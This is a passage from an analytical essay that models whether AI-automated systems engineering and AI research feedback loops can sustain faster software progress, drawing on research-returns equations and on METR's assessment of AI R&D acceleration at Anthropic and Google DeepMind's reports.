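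OpenAI's November paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for any exact method of multiplying matrices of practical size. For matrices with 16,384 rows, such a method could therefore reduce the number of these operations by at most a factor of about 2,900. The chip's memory would limit the speedup much sooner. An H100 needs about 11 milliseconds for an ordinary multiplication of this size at 80% of peak, and half a millisecond just to move the two inputs and the result. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would be only about 23 times as fast.

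### Whether these gains count as systems engineering

Supporters of the bounded-ceiling argument can reply that most of these gains are algorithmic. A method that needs fewer operations raises A in the formula for effective compute but does not change the ceiling on utilization, U. On this view, automated systems engineering still gives only a one-time gain.

But the usual formula for utilization does not follow this division. The rule of 6 assumes ordinary multiplication and leaves out attention and the optimizer, so some gains appear as higher U even though they come from doing less arithmetic.

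| Change | Utilization by the rule of 6 | Algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L2's kernels | Rises | Unchanged |
| Strassen's method | Rises, and could exceed 100% | Unchanged |
| Half the arithmetic in a step of Muon | Rises | Unchanged |
| Sparse attention | Rises | Depends on its effect on the loss |
| Mixture of experts | Usually falls | Rises |

The ceiling holds if systems engineering includes only changes that leave every mathematical operation in place. Further gains are then limited to the factor of about 1.6 to 4 that remains in today's training runs. This definition is consistent, but it guarantees the conclusion and excludes much of what AI systems already do. Hiverge's record, for example, combined a faster optimizer step with lower precision and a change to the model's connections. A laboratory could reach its utilization ceiling while the same AI agents went on to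 make new training methods practical.

Under a broader definition, automated engineers get credit for every improvement that would not have happened without them. Gains counted this way have no known ceiling, but the same gain can be counted twice. For example, Muon needed both a new idea for an optimizer and an approximation fast enough to use. There would have been no speedup if either had been missing, so each could be credited with the full factor of 1.5. Multiplying the two gives 2.25, but the number of tokens needed for training fell only by a factor of 1.5.

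Measuring the hardware time needed to reach a fixed result avoids having to decide which part of an improvement was systems work. The speedrun measures this time for a small model. Its record improved 15-fold in the first year and about 2.3-fold in the second, when AI systems began to contribute. The slowdown doesn't show that AI failed to help, because later improvements are harder to find. But there is no sign in the contest so far that automation has raised the rate of progress.

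## Whether savings compound through faster AI research

A laboratory can use the chips freed by an efficiency gain to run more experiments, whereas participants in the NanoGPT speedrun can't reuse the time they save. If those experiments lead to better training methods, a one-time saving could keep raising effective compute after utilization has reached its ceiling. The size of this effect depends on how much the extra compute speeds up research, and on whether the resulting software improvements speed up research in turn.

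### How a faster kernel helps researchers

The most direct benefit is more experiments per chip. Tuning software sooner for each new generation of chips could give a laboratory about 1.27 times as much computation, enough to run 127 experiments instead of 100. The extra 27 would probably be worth less than the average experiment, because researchers presumably run their most promising ones first.

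Automation also shortens the time from an idea to a working run. Suppose a researcher spends four days writing code for an experiment, one day debugging it and five days waiting for the run to finish. If AI did the coding and debugging almost instantly, the cycle would fall from ten days to five. Doubling the speed of the run would save only two and a half days.

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve also frees kernel engineers to work on more strategic optimization problems. They credit the new tiling rule with speeding up the Gemini team's research but don't say by how much.

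Code output is a poor measure of how much a laboratory's research has sped up. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code for the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, partly because research also needs compute (others at METR disagree with his analysis). If every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, and coding had taken half the time, even instant coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that Anthropic's staff now write much more code per project. A comment on Kwa's post describes a similar pattern in product development, where a team can test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

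Finally, the saved compute can train a better model, which may find the next optimization. Novikov and colleagues report that this loop yields moderate gains at Google and takes months. If a 1% saving improved AlphaEvolve enough to make its next saving 1.01%, and later savings kept growing at that rate, ten rounds would save a total of 10.5% instead of 10%. At six months a round, gaining that extra half a percentage point would take five years. A loop this weak hardly compounds, and most new savings would come from models that had improved for other reasons.

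Novikov and colleagues also suggest training the next base models to do on their own what AlphaEvolve now does through long searches. This could strengthen the feedback loop because the next AlphaEvolve would start from a better model. They have not published a test of this idea.

### A model of research

Economists often model research with an equation like this one:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ / S^β

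S is the level of software, here meaning algorithmic efficiency (A in the formula for effective compute). R is research input, a combination of labor and compute for experiments, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as software improves.

For software to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as S^β. Each doubling of research input then brings λ/β doublings of software in the long run. This ratio is r, the returns to research.

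Suppose software improves 3.5× a year while a laboratory's research compute grows 4× and its research labor 1.6×. If compute has a weight of 0.4 and labor 0.6, research input grows by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.3× a year, and r is ln(3.5) / ln(2.3) ≈ 1.5. This ratio fits λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

If the laboratory's compute rises once by a factor of 1.27, on top of its usual growth, software ends up 1.27^0.6 = 1.15 times as good as it would have been. The exponent is compute's weight times r, or 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The table shows how software reaches that level.

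| | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress per year | 3.77× | 3.66× | 3.59× | 3.52× | 3.50× |
| Software relative to no gain | 1.00× | 1.06× | 1.10× | 1.14× | 1.15× |

Progress speeds up at first, but the extra research uses up the easier ideas sooner, and the pace gradually returns to 3.5×. The lasting benefit is about six weeks of software progress. Together with the direct gain in computation, this makes effective compute 1.27 × 1.15 = 1.47 times as high. The research effect increases the one-time gain but does not raise the long-run growth rate.

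The same holds for all the capacity that training runs currently waste. If recovering it made experiments 1.6 to 4 times as fast, software would end up 1.3 to 2.3 times as good, a lead of three to eight months.

### When better software speeds up research

So far, software has not affected research input. Once AI systems do much of the research, it does, because more efficient models let the same chips run more AI researchers. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and R is proportional to S^φ. The equation becomes

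growth rate of S = constant × S^(φλ − β)

Growth accelerates if φλ > β, or equivalently if φ × r > 1. This product, f = φ × r, measures how much further improvement a given improvement causes. If f is 0.5, one doubling of software leads, through faster research, to another half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings. If f is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum.

The table compares two laboratories where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. In the first, software initially improves 3.5× a year. The second is identical except that better systems engineering lets its chips do 1.27 times as much work, both in running experiments and in running AI researchers.

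| f | First laboratory's software after 3 years | Second's advantage after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16× | 1.16× | 1.29× | 1.38× | 2.0× |
| 0.9 | 33× | 1.20× | 1.42× | 1.65× | 36× |
| 1.0 | 43× | 1.21× | 1.47× | 1.79× | no limit |
| 1.5 | 1,059× | 1.30× | 2.32× | 23× | no limit |

In every row, the second laboratory does research 15% faster at any given level of software, so it reaches each level in 13% less time. Progress that takes the first laboratory three years takes the second 2.6 years. The 1.27-fold gain therefore makes all later progress arrive sooner, which matters more the faster software is improving by then.

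If f is exactly 1, the second laboratory's software improves 4.2-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold for as long as the equation holds, so a one-time gain in computation leads to sustained faster growth in software. If f is 0.9, the advantage eventually stops growing, but this takes so many years that nobody could tell the two cases apart in practice.

In the last row, where f is 1.5, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good after about four years. Real algorithms have limits, so the acceleration would have to end sooner.

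Weaker feedback can also raise growth if the laboratory keeps buying chips. The feedback then multiplies the long-run growth rate of software by 1/(1 − f), so an f of 0.5 would double it. The gain depends on software continuing to add to research input, which a one-time saving does not do by itself.

### Estimating the returns to research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate such equations. The naive approach compares growth in research output with growth in research input, as in the example above. When there is enough data, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods make fuller use of it. The paper's case studies range from the productivity of whole economies to software.

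The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite, 1.2 to 1.9, would imply acceleration if research consisted only of thinking and AI did all of it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which presents the survey's results on software, warns that this conclusion depends critically on research being only thinking. Experiments probably drive much of the progress, and software improvements in other areas may not greatly reduce the resources they need. If so, the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth.

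The warning matters because labor and compute have grown together, which makes their effects on software hard to separate. In the example above, software improved 3.5-fold a year while labor grew 1.6-fold and compute fourfold. Those figures are consistent with very different returns to labor. If labor caused all the improvement, each doubling of labor would bring 2.7 doublings of software. If compute caused all of it, adding AI researchers would achieve nothing. With weights of 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for compute, each doubling of labor would bring 0.9 doublings, just short of the threshold.

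Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the survey, has objected that software progress has tracked hardware growth across fields. This pattern would appear if experiments were the main driver of software progress, but also if fields with growing budgets hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it doesn't settle the question.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but very uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out important factors. It argues for experiments instead of more analysis of old data. Researchers could, for example, give matched teams the same problem and different amounts of compute. If teams with ten times the compute made only slightly more progress than the others, more of the progress should be attributed to labor.

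### Whether experiments block the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought are more optimistic. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they argue that fully automated AI research could keep accelerating without more chips. They accept that experiments and long training runs slow this research down. But better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so they expect a laboratory to run its experiments faster and faster on the same hardware.

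In the example, the dispute is whether f is 0.9 or 1.5. If better software only adds AI researchers, it increases labor, which has a weight of 0.6, so f is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If it also reduces the compute each experiment needs by the same factor, it increases the whole research input, and f is 1.5.

Whether better software reduces the compute an experiment needs depends on what researchers need to test. If an experiment requires a model as good as last year's best, and software has improved 3.5-fold, the experiment needs only two sevenths of last year's compute. But suppose researchers trust a result only if the test uses at least 1% of the compute of the largest training run. Better algorithms then make the tested model stronger, but the test uses just as much compute. In work on number formats, Nvidia found a training technique that helped large models but made no difference in small ones,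 which suggests that at least some experiments are of this second kind.

Labor can't replace compute without limit, because a million researchers with one chip would spend most of their time waiting to use it. Using fixed weights ignores this limit by assuming that enough additional researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. A more general formula from economics has a parameter ρ, which is 0 for fixed weights and becomes more negative as a shortage of either input becomes harder to overcome. When ρ is negative and labor and compute start out equally important, unlimited labor on a fixed number of chips can raise research input by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ).

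One suggested range for ρ, borrowed from other fields, runs from −1.22 to −0.15. Infinitely many AI researchers would achieve only 1.8 times as much as the original team at −1.22, but could achieve 100 times as much at −0.15. This range is too wide to settle the objection, which Forethought's earlier paper on compute bottlenecks discusses.

Systems engineering lets the same chips run more experiments without any new algorithm. If the chips do 1.27 times as much work, the maximum research input also rises 1.27-fold, whatever ρ is. So the more compute limits research, the more a faster kernel helps compared with additional AI researchers. But if experiments have about as much room for improvement as training runs, systems engineering can increase the number of experiments only by the remaining factor of 1.6 to 4. Small experiments may have more room than that, since experts pay less attention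 to their code.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* guesses that there is a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. These years are measured at the recent pace of progress from compute and software together, though software alone would have to deliver the gains. At the 26-fold yearly growth in effective compute that follows from Ho and colleagues' estimates, three years of progress is a factor of about 18,000. Recovering all of today's unused capacity would supply 5 to 14% of that on a logarithmic scale, and nearly all the rest would have to come from algorithms and data.

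### If AI takes over only the systems work

AI could automate systems engineering well before it automates the rest of AI research. Suppose systems engineering makes up a fifth of research labor and AI takes over all of it, while people still do everything else. Labor has a weight of 0.6 in research input, so systems engineering has a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and f is 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18.

If more AI engineers could always make up for a lack of other inputs, the growth rate of software would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − 0.18) = 1.22. Software would then improve 4.6-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, which would be a sustained increase in growth. But the assumption is doubtful for systems work, because another thousand AI engineers would add little once the kernels are close to the hardware's limits and every experiment runs without delay.

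It seems more realistic that systems work stops taking up people's time. The former systems engineers could then do other research, which would raise the labor available for it by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. In the long run, this would make software 1.25^0.9 = 1.22 times as good. The number is the same as before, but here it is a one-time improvement of 22%, or about two months of progress.

The feedback gets stronger only as AI takes over more kinds of research. Better systems engineering could help bring this about by letting a laboratory train more capable models sooner. The efficiency gain would then make the acceleration start earlier, but would not sustain it.

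### Evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on a real laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

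The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

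METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI sped it up by a factor of roughly 1.6. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors contributed to the speedup in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

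*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If METR counted operations, large gains from better kernels would have shown up as faster growth in training compute, so the direct effect of systems engineering on training runs is probably not the main cause. Faster experiments and quicker debugging could still contribute, because they would show up as better algorithms.

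If compute contributed no more than before, progress from software must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Ho and colleagues attribute 0.30 of the 0.55 units of capability that frontier models gained each year to better software, and the other 0.25 to more compute. If Anthropic's progress had the same split, a 1.9-fold speedup would bring it to 1.05 units a year. If compute still contributed 0.25, software would have to contribute 0.80, about 2.7 times as much as before.

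A year of faster progress does not show that the growth rate has risen permanently. In the research model without feedback, a one-time 3.2-fold increase in research input would immediately double the pace of software progress. The pace would then fall to 1.4 times its original level after one year and 1.2 times after two. Scores from 2027 and 2028 should show whether Anthropic's acceleration fades in the same way.

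Progress across Anthropic's released models looks even more like a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public data could fit one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks unreleased models do not fit this pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against the view that experiments already limit research. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

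METR had access to separate data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, but the published report does not break the acceleration down by stage or give figures for kernels, utilization or distributed training. The public therefore cannot tell how much systems engineering contributed, though Anthropic may know.

Anthropic's statements have changed within a few months. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company put the acceleration from AI below a factor of 2 in its public risk report in August. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

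Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed this early-warning threshold, although it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic did not mention systems engineering as a separate cause.

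### Evidence from Google

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speedup in the company's AI progress. According to Decrypt's summary, AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

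Six weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he credited it with both better models and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

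Both statements may be true. Three of the four models came out after Argon, so the later ones may have benefited more from AI. Releases can also become more frequent without capabilities improving faster. In the research model, ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs ever more research input to keep its pace. AI could supply much of that input while the index rises as steadily as before. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to show which explanation is right.

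According to Faisal, AI now helps Google's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. Debugging and some of the tuning can be systems engineering, but the rest is machine learning research. If all of Google's experiments had sped up by the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in Gemini's training, then under the research model, software would eventually be 0.6% better, a gain far too small to notice in an index of capabilities.
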